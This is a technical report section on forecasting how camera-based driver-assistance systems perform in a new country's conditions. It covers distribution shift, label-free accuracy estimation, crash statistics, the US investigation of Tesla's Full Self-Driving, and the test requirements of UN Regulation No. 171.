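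A hypothetical detector classifies every vehicle with a narrow silhouette as a motorcycle and every vehicle with a wide one as something else. At home, 20% of vehicles are motorcycles. Of these, 90% look narrow, as do 10% of other vehicles, so the detector is wrong about 10% of all vehicles. In the new country, 58% of silhouettes are narrow, compared with 26% at home, and nobody has labelled the vehicles there.

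If this is covariate shift, meaning a narrow silhouette is as likely to be a motorcycle as it was at home, the forecast error is 19%. If it is prior probability shift, meaning motorcycles have become more common but look the same as before, they must now make up 60% of vehicles, and the forecast error is still 10%. The footage fits both cases, so someone has to count actual motorcycles, perhaps from a vehicle register or a short roadside survey, to find out which one applies.

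Failures caused by different traffic rules are harder to predict, because the footage may look the same in both countries. If a right turn on red is legal in the home country, a recording of one counts as a success there. Reweighting the home recordings to match Belgian conditions still counts that turn as a success, even though it is illegal in Belgium, however carefully the analyst estimates the weights.

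### Forecasting from the model's own confidence

A network that classifies images normally attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each answer. The simplest way to forecast its accuracy on local images is to average its confidence over an unlabelled sample of them, (1/n)·Σcᵢ. This average would equal the accuracy if each confidence matched the probability that the answer was correct, but networks tend to be overconfident. Engineers can correct this with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant fitted on home data, but the correction seldom holds in unfamiliar surroundings.

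*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) analyses why a detector's average confidence overestimates its performance. Averaging confidence in effect treats the detector's top choice as correct, so a confident mistake raises the estimate. The paper instead compares the detector's outputs with the class frequencies in its training labels. This should help when the surroundings change but the mix of objects doesn't. It looks risky in a city with twenty times as many motorcycles, because even a correct detector's outputs would differ from the training frequencies.

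Difference of confidence is a simple correction that forecasts local accuracy by taking the accuracy at home and adding the change in average confidence from home to local images. If accuracy was 90% at home and average confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.88, the forecast is 83%.

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which forecasts a model's accuracy on local images from labelled home images and unlabelled local ones. The analyst chooses a threshold t so that the share of home images with confidence above t equals the model's accuracy at home. The forecast is the share of local images with confidence above t. For example, if the model is right about 900 of 1,000 home images, t is the confidence that exactly 900 of them exceed, say 0.72. If 780 of 1,000 local images exceed 0.72, the forecast accuracy is 78%.

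They compared the method with other methods on many image and text datasets, but not on driving. The table gives the forecast's average absolute error in percentage points, after temperature scaling. Two-model disagreement forecasts the error rate as the share of images on which two separately trained copies of a model make different predictions.

| Method | Satellite images | Photographs with artificial noise or blur | Objects of familiar subtypes | Objects of new subtypes |
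|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 4.3 | 10.1 | 17.2 | 31.5 |
| Average confidence | 12.8 | 8.5 | 16.1 | 29.9 |
| Difference of confidence | 4.5 | 7.9 | 15.6 | 29.3 |
| Two-model disagreement | 5.7 | 6.3 | 16.6 | 29.6 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 2.7 | 2.5 | 10.2 | 20.1 |

Thresholding has the lowest error in every column. An error of 2.5 points would be good enough for many decisions. But the last column most resembles a move abroad, because the classes stay the same while the test contains subtypes that the model never saw in training, much as African minibuses are an unfamiliar subtype of bus. The forecast in that column is typically 20 points off, which would make it of little use to an authority.

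The threshold can also become invalid. Using a simplified mathematical model, Garg and colleagues show that the method overestimates accuracy when the reliable evidence in each image is weaker in the new place than at home. Worn lane markings might have this effect if most of the markings in the home data were fresh.

### A test on lane detection

Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025), in *LanePerf*, adapted these methods to driving images. Wu and Slieter work at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, and the study's aim was to avoid labelling the huge amount of video that a fleet collects each day. It forecasts the F1 score of a lane detector, which combines recall with precision (the share of reported lanes that are real):

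F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Average confidence is a poor estimate of the F1 score here, because a detector gives confidences only for the lanes it reports. If it correctly finds one of four lanes with 90% confidence, the average confidence is 0.9. The detector's precision is 1 and its recall is 0.25, so its F1 score is only 0.4. When the detector reports no lanes, there are no confidences to average, and the standard methods can't tell whether the road has no markings or snow is hiding them.

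LanePerf is a second network that forecasts a lane detector's F1 score from features of the whole image and of each reported lane. When the detector reports no lanes, LanePerf substitutes a placeholder that it learned in training. Wu and colleagues trained it on labelled images from the original conditions and tested it on other scenes, weather and times of day. Its average error was 0.117 on the 0-to-1 F1 scale, lower than that of any of the five older methods. The rank correlation between forecast and true scores was 0.727, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

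These results are accurate enough to decide where to test first, but too imprecise to decide whether a detector passes, since one with a true score of 0.70 could easily get a predicted score of 0.58 or 0.82. The method also wasn't tested in a new country, because the images come from OpenLane, which uses Waymo's American recordings. Before relying on such a tool abroad, a vendor should label a few hundred local images and measure the tool's error on them.

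### Distance between home and local images

Another group of methods measures how far the local images lie from the home ones. The network turns each image or object into a list of numbers, its features. The Fréchet distance compares the averages μ and the covariances Σ (the spread of the features and how they vary together) of the two sets:

d = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. To convert distance into a predicted score, the analyst fits a line from distance to score using several labelled datasets with different amounts of shift, then applies it to the local distance. LanePerf beat five methods, including this one, in Wu and colleagues' comparison.

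The fitted line is the weak part. Garg and colleagues tested the same kind of fit, using difference of confidence to measure shift. On one group of datasets, fitting a line on familiar subtypes cut the average error on new subtypes from 24.4 points to 13.3. Average thresholded confidence had an error of 10.2 points on the same new subtypes without a fitted line, so switching to that method would have reduced the error more than using the extra labelled datasets did.

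A large distance may also be harmless. Palm trees and red soil move the features far without making a lane harder to follow, whereas a different rule about turning on red may hardly move them.

An authority can use a network other than the vendor's to measure how far local scenes are from the vendor's training data. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses large general-purpose image models to detect unfamiliar driving scenes without access to the driving software. The authority still needs a sample of the vendor's training images for comparison. The result would be a list of local scenes that the vendor's data hardly covers, which is useful for planning tests even if it doesn't predict a failure rate.

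### Lines through many models

Forecasts can also use the scores of other models. If a researcher plots many models' accuracy at home against their accuracy elsewhere, the points often fall close to a straight line once both axes use a probit scale, which stretches the differences near 0% and 100%. This pattern is known as accuracy on the line:

Φ⁻¹(local accuracy) = a·Φ⁻¹(home accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into the matching point on a normal curve. Several models with known scores in both places determine a and b, and a new model then needs only a home score. Somebody still has to label local data once.

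Agreement on the line estimates local accuracy without labels for the local images. The analyst measures how often pairs of models give the same answer on home images and on local ones, and assumes that the line through these points has the same slope and intercept as the line relating home accuracy to local accuracy. In an invented example, pairs of models that agree on 90% of home images agree on 75% of local ones, and pairs that agree on 95% at home agree on 82% locally. The line through these two points predicts that a model with 92% accuracy at home will have about 78% accuracy locally.

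Both methods fail for a model that doesn't lie on the line. When Embacher and colleagues moved detectors from one car's cameras to another's, StreamPETR went from beating DETR3D to falling well behind it, so no rising line passes through both. Agnihotri and colleagues found a much closer correlation between artificial and real weather for snow than for fog, which suggests the fit also depends heavily on the condition.

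The two-model disagreement method in Garg's comparison is related to agreement on the line but simpler, and it was off by almost 30 points on new subtypes. Two networks trained on the same German buses can agree, wrongly, that a minibus is a car. Wu and colleagues left agreement methods out of their study because they require training several models. A vendor could use successive versions of its software instead, but these probably share too many mistakes for their agreement to be good evidence that they are right.

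All of these methods estimate the accuracy of one component, and most need confidence scores or features that a production car doesn't export. None gives the number of dangerous errors per kilometre that the reweighting formula needs.

### Crash counts by weather and light

Crash records count the outcome an authority cares about, in cars with real drivers, but they give only the numerator of a failure rate. The denominator is the distance driven with the system on in the same conditions, and usually only the manufacturer could calculate it.

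Researchers can partly avoid this problem with a case-control comparison, checking whether a condition is more common in crashes with the system on than in crashes of ordinary drivers. Suppose 30 of 200 crashes with the system on happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 100 of 2,000 crashes without it. The odds ratio is (30/170)/(100/1,900) ≈ 3.4, which seems to show a serious weakness in low sun.

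Suppose owners use the system mostly for commuting, so that 12% of the distance driven with it is at dawn or dusk, compared with 5% of the distance driven manually. That difference alone would produce an odds ratio of about 2.6, leaving a factor of about 1.3 for the system's own disadvantage in low light. (All these numbers are invented.) Matching crashes by road type or place removes some differences between the groups, but it can't show how much people used the system in each kind of light.

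Reporting may also depend on conditions. A manufacturer learns more about a crash if the car transmits its data, and a police officer who records the weather as "clear" may not have noticed the sun in the camera's line of sight. Combining automated taxis and driver-assistance systems under one label adds another problem, because they have different sensors, routes and supervision.

### The US investigation of Tesla's system

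The largest public inquiry into a driver-assistance system under specific conditions concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. The agency examined whether the system could detect such conditions and respond properly, whether similar crashes had occurred, and what Tesla had changed.

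On 18 March 2026, NHTSA (2026) closed that evaluation and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which examines a suspected defect in more depth. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports that the agency was examining six more for a possible connection.

Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. Its software includes a degradation detection system that is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect the problem or gave no warning until just before impact. In further crashes identified through Tesla's answers, it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

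The agency's account shows how slowly such evidence accumulates. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it under the federal crash-reporting order on 27 June 2024. Tesla began developing an update to the detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

Nine crashes are too few to estimate r(s) in the reweighting formula. Even if the distance driven were known exactly, the 95% Poisson interval around nine events would run from about 4 to 17. The count may also be too low, because NHTSA found that limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with the system engaged. Data from a larger fleet would improve the forecast only if someone could identify the kilometres driven in snow with the system on and find the failures among them. This applies even to Tesla's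 whole fleet, which the company has claimed drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. At that pace, it would cover the 2.5 million km of the earlier example in about eleven minutes.

In July, NHTSA (2026) sent Tesla a long information request, with answers due by 12 August. It asks for much of what a forecaster would want:

- the distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
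- the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training, validation and test data of two versions of the detection software
- the correct and false alarms of each version
- the time between the first sign of reduced visibility and the warning to the driver

The request also covers mileage by month, car model and driving mode, but not by weather or light, so even a complete answer would leave the failure rate in fog unknown. It also wouldn't help much with predicting failures in a Nordic winter, because the agency defines reduced visibility as airborne obscurants or light sources that the car cannot clear. That definition excludes ordinary rain, darkness and snow lying on lane markings.

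Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the investigation was still under way in October 2026 and covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It lists no recall resulting from the investigation. The case is good evidence of a kind of failure that an importing country should include in its local tests, but it provides no failure rate to multiply by the local share of foggy days.

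### Conditions that change together

The reweighting formula uses a constant failure rate for snow, but that rate can vary with other conditions, such as darkness. Suppose the 10 failures per 10,000 km in the first example are an average of 6 in daylight and 22 in the dark, with a quarter of snowy driving at home done in the dark. In a northern country, that share might be 60%. The failure rate in snow would then be 15.6, and the forecast would rise from 3.25 to 4.37, even with the same weather shares and software. Adding a separate term for snow in the dark corrects this, but leaves only one observed snow failure from which to estimate two rates.

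Some combinations of conditions involve the road layout. Digital Trends reports that a driver said his Tesla did not slow for a railway crossing in fog while a train was passing, and that he swerved at the last moment. A forecast based on separate failure rates for fog and for crossings would have required a guess about how the two combine.

Others involve the driver. According to Digital Trends, Tesla's owner's manual warned that camera-based monitoring of the driver's attention would not activate in poor light or when sunglasses hid the eyes. People put on sunglasses when the sun is low, which is also when glare can blind the forward cameras. The system's errors (e in the earlier formula e × m) and the share that the driver misses (m) may therefore rise together, in which case multiplying their separate averages would underestimate the harm.

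Failure rates also depend on when drivers choose to use the system. If cautious owners in the home country switch it off in heavy snow, the recorded rate covers only light snow. Buyers abroad who have seen more snow, or more advertising, may leave it on. NHTSA has asked Tesla to account for a post claiming that its system "can drive in whiteout conditions", and a buyer who believes that will use the system more in heavy snow, which weather records don't show. Vendors often count interventions as failures, but a nervous driver intervenes earlier than a relaxed one, so the same software can produce different rates on the same road.

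The forecast should list conditions missing from the home data separately. If 7% of local driving takes place on surfaces or among vehicles with no home recordings, leaving that driving out of the sum is equivalent to giving it a failure rate of zero. The vendor should instead state that its forecast covers 93% of local driving. It can then show how different failure rates in the remaining 7% would change the total. At 50 failures per 10,000 km, that 7% would add 3.5 failures per 10,000 km to the total, more than everything else in the example combined.

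### Forecasts for software that has changed

A forecast also becomes outdated when the vendor updates the system. Tesla began releasing version 15 to early users in November 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces release notes in which the company claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions. The company also promises better speed control in bad weather, and attention monitoring that works more often with hats and sunglasses but is less strict in the faster driving profiles. The crashes under investigation in the United States happened with older versions, so their pattern may not apply to version 15, which could perform better or worse.

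A single improvement factor is hard to use abroad. Suppose an update to the invented system cuts failures 25-fold in dry weather, rain and fog but does nothing for snow. The home rate falls from 1.31 to about 0.15 per 10,000 km, nearly a ninefold improvement. The rate abroad falls only from 3.25 to 2.05, and almost every remaining failure happens in snow. If drivers pay less attention as failures on dry roads become rarer, the new version could be more dangerous in winter than the old one. An authority should therefore ask for new failure rates for each condition whenever the software changes substantially.

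## Track tests, road tests and how many kilometres are enough

A dataset can show whether a detector finds a pedestrian in snow, but whether the car stops in time also depends on when it brakes, how hard it brakes and how well its tyres grip. Only a physical test of the finished car covers all of these at once. Physical tests also avoid the access problems of recorded data, because testers can see whether a car stops without its camera feed or a security key. However, they produce far fewer results. A test set may contain thousands of labelled pedestrians, but a track team has one dummy and perhaps a few dozen runs a day.

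A car braking from speed v at a constant deceleration a stops in v²/2a. From 80 km/h, that is 49 metres at 5 m/s², which any dry road allows. It is 99 metres on packed snow that allows 2.5 m/s², and 247 metres on ice that allows 1 m/s². A system that starts braking 80 metres from a stopped lorry would therefore pass a test on dry tarmac but hit the lorry on that snow, even if its cameras worked equally well on both.

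### Base tests and extended tests

Annex 4 of UN Regulation No. 171 describes the physical tests for a DCAS. The authority, or a technical service acting for it, must carry out or witness all of them. The manufacturer first declares what the system can do, such as the highest speed from which it will stop for a stationary car without the driver's help. A base test then checks that claim under fixed conditions. Extended tests vary the conditions to check whether the system "unreasonably" switches its control strategy. UNECE does not define "unreasonably" in numbers.

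The original text has thirteen scenarios with other road users, five for motorways and eight for other roads. The authority uses those that fit the system's declared boundaries. The table describes some of them.

| Scenario | Base test | What the extended tests change |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle on a straight road | Car approaches within 0.5 m of the target's centreline | Type of vehicle, offset, direction it faces (non-motorway systems) |
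| Vehicle ahead swerves around a stationary one | Car at 70 km/h, vehicle ahead at 50 km/h, swerving 3 s before it would hit | Type of stationary vehicle, timing, speeds, sharpness of the swerve |
| Vehicle cuts in | At 10 km/h in front of a car at 50 km/h; at 70 km/h in front of a car at 120 km/h | Type of vehicle, timing, speeds, sharpness of the move |
| Pedestrian crosses | Dummy at 5 km/h, at right angles to the car's path | Size, speed, angle |
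| Bicycle crosses | Dummy at 15 km/h, hidden while it accelerates | Speed, angle, offset |
| Car turns across oncoming traffic | Target at up to 60 km/h | Type of vehicle, overlap, lane positions, blocked target lane |

In the faster cut-in, the other vehicle finishes its lane change when the car is closing at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and is 1.5 seconds from hitting it. If the car starts braking only then, it must decelerate at 13.9/(2 × 1.5) ≈ 4.6 m/s² to avoid a collision. On snow that limits braking to 2.5 m/s², it would have to start 2.8 seconds before the collision, while the other vehicle was still changing lanes. A pass on a dry track does not show that the system can recognise a cut-in that early.

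In one of the lane-keeping tests, the car follows a bend that requires 80 to 90% of the maximum sideways acceleration declared by the manufacturer. If that maximum is 3 m/s², a bend with a radius of 300 metres would meet this requirement at 100 km/h. On ice that allows 1 m/s², the car would slide off the same bend above about 62 km/h.

Annex 4 does not require any of this on snow or ice. The test surface must provide at least the grip that the scenario needs, which in practice points to dry tarmac. Only one of the thirteen scenarios, a pedestrian crossing at a junction, has extended tests that include a change of visibility, such as night. None includes an animal. For untested conditions within the declared boundaries, the manufacturer must satisfy the authority through an audit of its documents that the car remains under safe control, so the authority can assess winter performance from documents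 alone.

The authority may add tests, however, because UNECE presents these as a minimum. In the extended tests, "a different type or category" of vehicle could be a minibus or a snowplough, and an authority with a local specification would know which to pick. The tester may also combine several changes in one run, such as parking a lorry both off-centre and at an angle. This saves time, but if the system fails, someone must test the changes separately to find the cause.

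The driver is not allowed to correct the steering during these runs, so the results show the system's error rate but not how often a driver would catch the errors.

### Ninety per cent of how many tests?

A system counts as having a declared capability if it behaves as required in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. The manufacturer provides the evidence in its documents. The regulation sets no minimum number of tests, so nine successes in ten attempts would satisfy its wording.

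If a system passes each run with probability p, it passes n runs in a row with probability pⁿ. After n straight passes, the lowest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the p for which pⁿ = 0.05, or p = 0.05^(1/n). For ten straight passes, that is 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74. A system that fails a quarter of the time would still pass all ten runs in about one of every eighteen such tests. Showing a success rate of at least 90% with the same confidence takes 29 straight passes, and more runs if any fail.

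| Result | Success rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 passes in 2 runs | 22% |
| 9 in 10 | 61% |
| 10 in 10 | 74% |
| 29 in 29 | 90% |
| 45 in 46 | 90% |
| 59 in 61 | 90% |
| 90 in 100 | 84% |

The authority's own check is much shorter. It runs each base test at least twice and, if one run fails, repeats it once. Two successes are enough, provided that the manufacturer's evidence is also sufficient. A system with success rate p therefore passes a scenario with probability p² + 2p²(1 − p). This is 97% for a system that succeeds in 90% of its runs, 78% for one that succeeds in 70%, and 50% for one that succeeds in half.

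Testing many scenarios makes the check stricter. Suppose a system passes a scenario by succeeding in at least two of three runs, and the results are independent. A system that succeeds in 70% of runs then has only a 9% chance of passing all ten scenarios, and one that succeeds in 80% has a 33% chance. A system that just meets the 90% standard would fail at least one scenario about a quarter of the time. The authority can also ask for more runs, and should when it doubts a particular claim.

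These formulas assume that each run is independent. Thirty runs with the same dummy on the same afternoon share most of their conditions, as frames from one drive do, so they are closer to one trial than to thirty. They are useful for showing that the system is consistent, but they give little evidence of how it would respond to a child in a dark snowsuit. Once a system has passed a few identical runs, an authority will learn more by changing the target, the light or the surface.

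A 90% success rate is also a modest standard for stopping in front of a pedestrian. However, the test uses the highest speed the manufacturer has declared, so the system should do better at lower speeds, and a supervising driver is supposed to intervene when it fails.

### The drive on public roads

After the track tests, the authority drives the car in traffic or watches someone else drive it. UNECE recommends doing the track tests first but does not require it. The table shows what the regulation requires of the drive and what it leaves unspecified.

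| Subject | What Annex 4 requires | What the authority decides |
|---|---|---|
| Country | At least one country where the system will operate | Which country, and whether to add others |
| Route | Challenging situations, such as tight bends and changing speed limits | The roads |
| Length | Enough to assess all the relevant requirements, apart from dangerous situations and failures | The hours and kilometres |
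| Light | Different times of day and light levels, within the declared boundaries | The times |
| Weather | Conditions near the declared limits, with changing visibility or road surface as examples | Whether to wait for snow, rain or fog |
| Manoeuvres | Those the manufacturer declares, such as turns and roundabouts | How often to repeat each one |

An authority could meet these requirements by testing only in June, in one country with a mild climate. If a relevant situation does not come up during the drive, the manufacturer can submit evidence from its own validation instead, and the authority judges whether that evidence is good enough. The Dutch authority had to make these choices for Tesla's system, and other countries that recognise its approval rely on them.

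The drive is still worth doing, because it can expose problems that no track scenario tests for, such as hesitating at every roundabout. But a short drive is likely to reveal only frequent faults. If a fault occurs on average once in 1,000 km, a drive of 1,000 km has a 63% chance of revealing it. For a fault that occurs on average once in 10,000 km, the chance is about 10%. The authority may log or request any data the system uses or produces, and it should use this power because the logs may show near-misses that the driver didn't notice.

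### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The rules described above come from the regulation's original text. A first series of amendments has been binding since 26 September 2025 on the countries that apply the regulation, according to a notice from the United Nations (2025). It covers systems that start manoeuvres themselves and allows some to skip requests to put hands on the wheel, according to *UN R171* (2024), a page in the GlobalAutoRegs database of vehicle rules. The rules rest on data from a limited number of vehicles, according to a new paragraph in the official Spanish version, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025). Countries adopted a second series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

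Other proposals from 2026 concern the tests directly. One would clarify the requirements for base and extended tests in the original text (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The amended version adds a provision on outcomes that testers cannot repeat, according to the list of amended paragraphs in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). A parallel proposal for the first series, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), links repeatability to "non-rule-based" algorithms, presumably meaning neural networks. A network's response can depend on tiny differences in the images, so two runs that look identical to the tester may end differently. This is a good reason to require more runs, but the list of amended paragraphs includes neither the rule of two successes nor the provisions on the public-road drive.

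GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that UNECE's working party on automated vehicles adopted these proposals in May and sent them to a vote in November 2026. At the January meeting, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's representative raised a similar question. The task force's chair replied that each new series adds uses for the systems and is not a response to safety deficiencies. This explains the frequent amendments but is not evidence of safety. In May, China also objected that a proposed category of "highway-like" roads did not fit its own road classification, so even the terms of a test may not transfer between countries.

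### The rule of three

Deaths are too rare for a test drive to measure, but a long record without any can put an upper limit on their rate. If deaths occur independently at an average rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of none in n kilometres is e^(−λn). The highest rate that such a record leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 0.05:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

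This is the rule of three. After 1 million km without a death, the true rate could still be 3 per million km, which is 3,000 per billion. If human drivers cause 5 deaths per billion km, an assumed figure, then matching them takes

n = 3/(5 × 10⁻⁹) = 600 million km

without a single death. A hundred test cars that each drove 500 km a day would need about 33 years. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 950 million km.

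Even a system with half the death rate of human drivers would probably fail this test. Over 600 million km, it would be involved in 1.5 deaths on average, and the chance of none is only 22%. An authority that required no deaths over that distance would therefore reject such a system nearly four times out of five.

Customers cover such distances much faster than test fleets. If a million of them each used the system for 20 km a day, they would reach 600 million km in a month. But someone would have to find every death that occurred while the system was in use, including those the manufacturer did not hear about. The death rate also has to be compared with that of human drivers on the same kinds of road, because motorways have fewer deaths per kilometre than rural roads. The results depend on the drivers as well as the system. Professional test drivers, who expect errors and stay alert, may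 prevent crashes that an ordinary owner would not.

The larger problem for an importing country is that most of this distance is driven in other countries. The table divides 600 million km equally among ten countries, then assumes that a quarter of the driving is in winter and 40% of winter driving is in the dark.

| Part of the record | Distance without a death | Highest plausible rate per billion km |
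|---|---|---|
| All countries, all year | 600 million km | 5 |
| One country | 60 million km | 50 |
| One country in winter | 15 million km | 200 |
| One country in winter, after dark | 6 million km | 500 |

The combined record sets an upper limit only on the average death rate across the countries. One country could have a rate of 50 deaths per billion km, ten times the assumed human rate, and still have a 5% chance of recording no deaths in its 60 million km. Combining the records gives a stricter limit for each country only if the system is equally safe in all of them, which is what local testing is meant to check. Showing that the rate is at most 5 per billion km in each of ten countries in each of four seasons would take 24 billion km.

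An authority therefore has to count more frequent events. To show that drivers need to prevent a collision less than once in 10,000 km, it needs 30,000 km with no such interventions, or about 47,000 km with one. Two cars driving 500 km a day could cover the shorter distance in a month. That is feasible for one winter, but not for each road surface if the routes are random. Thin ice made up 4% of the observations on Finland's minor roads, so 30,000 km on thin ice would take about 750,000 km of ordinary winter driving there. Test drivers would have to use forecasts to find icy roads.

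Nobody knows how many interventions correspond to one death, and the ratio may differ between a motorway and an icy village street. Intervention counts are better for comparing the same system across places, provided that the same drivers use the same rule for when to step in.

### Ice, fog and rain to order

Manufacturers already test brakes and stability control at winter proving grounds in the far north of Sweden and Finland, on frozen lakes and prepared snow tracks. There, unlike on public roads, testers can run a driver-assistance system through the same slippery bend twenty times in a day, with measured grip and nothing to hit. The grounds are well suited to checking whether the system slows the car when the surface gets worse, and whether the car stays stable if it doesn't slow.

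Frozen-lake tracks are less suited to testing perception. A frozen lake has no kerbs, parked cars or oncoming lorries throwing up snow, and its only lanes are those the staff have ploughed. Annex 4's tolerances are also hard to meet on ice. The pedestrian dummy must move at between 4.6 and 5 km/h and meet the car within 20 cm of its centreline, while the car keeps to its test speed. A local winter test may need wider tolerances, and more runs to make up for them. The ice changes during the day as tyres polish it and the sun warms it, so testers should measure grip before and after each series.

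Fog is harder to schedule, so some test centres produce it in closed halls, with nozzles that can also make rain. Fog reduces contrast exponentially with distance. An object at distance d keeps a fraction e^(−3d/V) of its contrast, where V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. At a visibility of 100 metres, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 22% of their contrast. At a visibility of 50 metres, the same pedestrian keeps 5%. By controlling the visibility, a tester can find the fog density at which the system stops responding and compare it with the declared boundary.

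The length of the hall limits the test speed. Annex 4 requires the system to be active at least 10 seconds or 250 metres before the target, whichever is shorter. At 50 km/h the distance is 139 metres, which would fit in a hall 200 metres long. At 100 km/h it is 250 metres, so the car would start its approach outside in clear air. This is a useful test because it resembles driving into a fog bank, but it differs from driving for an hour in fog while moisture collects on the lenses.

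Artificial weather can also have the wrong physical properties. Large raindrops need to fall roughly ten metres to reach full speed, so drops from a low ceiling hit the windscreen more gently than real ones. Fog with smaller droplets than natural fog may look the same to a person but scatter a lidar's beam differently. Artificial rain also seldom comes with wind, spray from lorries or a grey sky. A centre can check its artificial fog by running the same car past the same target in natural fog on a few mornings. If the system detects the target at 60 metres in the hall but only at 40 metres outside at the same measured visibility, the hall test is too easy.

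### Variations in consumer tests

Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars star ratings, has also moved away from testing only under ideal conditions. Its 2026 protocols add robustness variations to the standard crash-avoidance scenarios. Testers change details such as the lighting or the target to check whether a car that brakes correctly in the standard scenario still does so in a slightly different one. This makes it harder for manufacturers to tune a car to a published test, which is also a risk with Annex 4 because its base scenarios are published.

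Euro NCAP's ratings are only partly relevant to an imported driver-assistance system. Emergency braking intervenes briefly when a collision is close, while a DCAS has to choose a suitable speed long before that. A good result shows that the car's emergency braking is useful, but not that the DCAS would prevent situations that require it. Euro NCAP also rates cars for Europe as a whole and cannot refuse approval. But an authority could borrow its method at little cost by repeating each standard scenario with a local change, such as a yellow-backed warning sign, a low winter sun or a dummy in dark clothes against a snowbank.

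### When a simulation counts as evidence

Nobody can stage every such combination, so the regulation lets manufacturers simulate variations of a physical test if the authority agrees. Annex 5, which consists mostly of recommendations, describes how to judge whether a simulation can be trusted. The assessment covers five properties: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces reality, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether its users are properly trained, and whether it suits its purpose.

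The assessment begins with how much the simulation influences a decision and how much harm a wrong decision could cause. A simulation used as the deciding evidence on whether a car brakes for pedestrians needs a full assessment, while one with little influence on a harmless decision may need none. The manufacturer then documents the software versions, the origin of its data and the assumptions behind its models. Verification checks the calculation, for example whether the program contains numerical errors and which inputs affect the result most. Validation compares simulated runs with physical ones, using measures such as the detection rate, the car's position over time and the moment when it starts to brake.

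The last step is to estimate the remaining uncertainty and carry it through to the result. Suppose a simulated car stops 1.5 metres short of a pedestrian. If physical tests on dry tarmac show that real stopping points scatter around the simulated ones with a standard deviation of 0.8 metres, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the real car has about a 3% chance of reaching the pedestrian. If the standard deviation on snow is 3 metres, the chance is 31%. The simulation gives the same answer in both cases, and only the comparison with physical tests shows how far to rely on it. (These figures are invented.)

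Annex 5 sets no numerical tolerance for the match. The manufacturer proposes one and justifies it, and the authority may run its own tests and ask for a repeat if the results differ too much. UNECE also recommends that the assessor not replace the manufacturer's judgment of the simulation team's expertise with its own, which seems too deferential when the team has never worked with snow.

For an imported system, the origin of the validation data matters most. The validation scenarios should cover the declared boundaries as far as possible, so a simulator checked only against Californian test drives has no established accuracy on a Finnish winter road. Running more simulations doesn't help, because they all repeat the same error if the simulated snow is unrealistic. A vendor can instead drive a few dozen physical runs on snow, measuring grip and recording camera images, and reproduce each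 one in the simulator. If the simulated car brakes half a second earlier than the real one did, the snow model needs correcting before anyone uses it for conditions that nobody has driven.

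## What vendors must disclose to regulators

A few weeks of track and road tests cannot cover a country's winter, so an authority takes most of its evidence from the manufacturer's documents. Under UN Regulation No. 171, one authority assesses these documents, and other countries that recognise its approval rely on the questions it asked.

In its requirements, UNECE writes "the system shall" where a system must always comply, "shall aim to" where circumstances may prevent compliance, and "shall be designed to" where tests cannot establish compliance and the authority must examine the design. A manufacturer whose system misses an aim or a design goal can still get approval by explaining why and showing that the system remains free of unreasonable risk. Its risk must be no higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations within the system boundaries. The regulation doesn't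 specify which human drivers to compare with. On Finland's minor roads, there are fewer fatal accidents per kilometre on snow than on bare road, so local drivers would probably be a harder standard in winter than an international average.

### The application file

The table lists the main descriptions that a manufacturer submits, with a use that an importing country could make of each.

| Description | What the manufacturer states | Use for local conditions |
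|---|---|---|
| Detection capabilities | What each feature can detect, and the limits of that ability | Shows whether the manufacturer has considered fog or slippery roads |
| Activation conditions | Lowest and highest speed of each feature, and conditions such as road type, lane width, time of day or weather | Shows whether the system should work at night or in snowfall |
| Lane information | Whether steering assistance continues with one lane marking, a bare road edge, or only kerbs and parked cars | Suggests how the car will behave when snow hides the markings |
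| Declaration of capability | Speeds from which the system avoids certain collisions, road events it can handle, traffic rules it obeys | Provides claims that a local test can check |

Appendix 3 of Annex 3 gives manufacturers a guidance list of conditions to consider when they describe the system's limits. It includes the type and grip of the road surface, lane markings, roadworks, fog, temperature, precipitation and light. The entries are only examples, but the manufacturer must at least take the relevant ones into account. The list has no separate entries for snow and rain. The road users it includes are motor vehicles, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians, so a manufacturer could cover every entry without mentioning moose.

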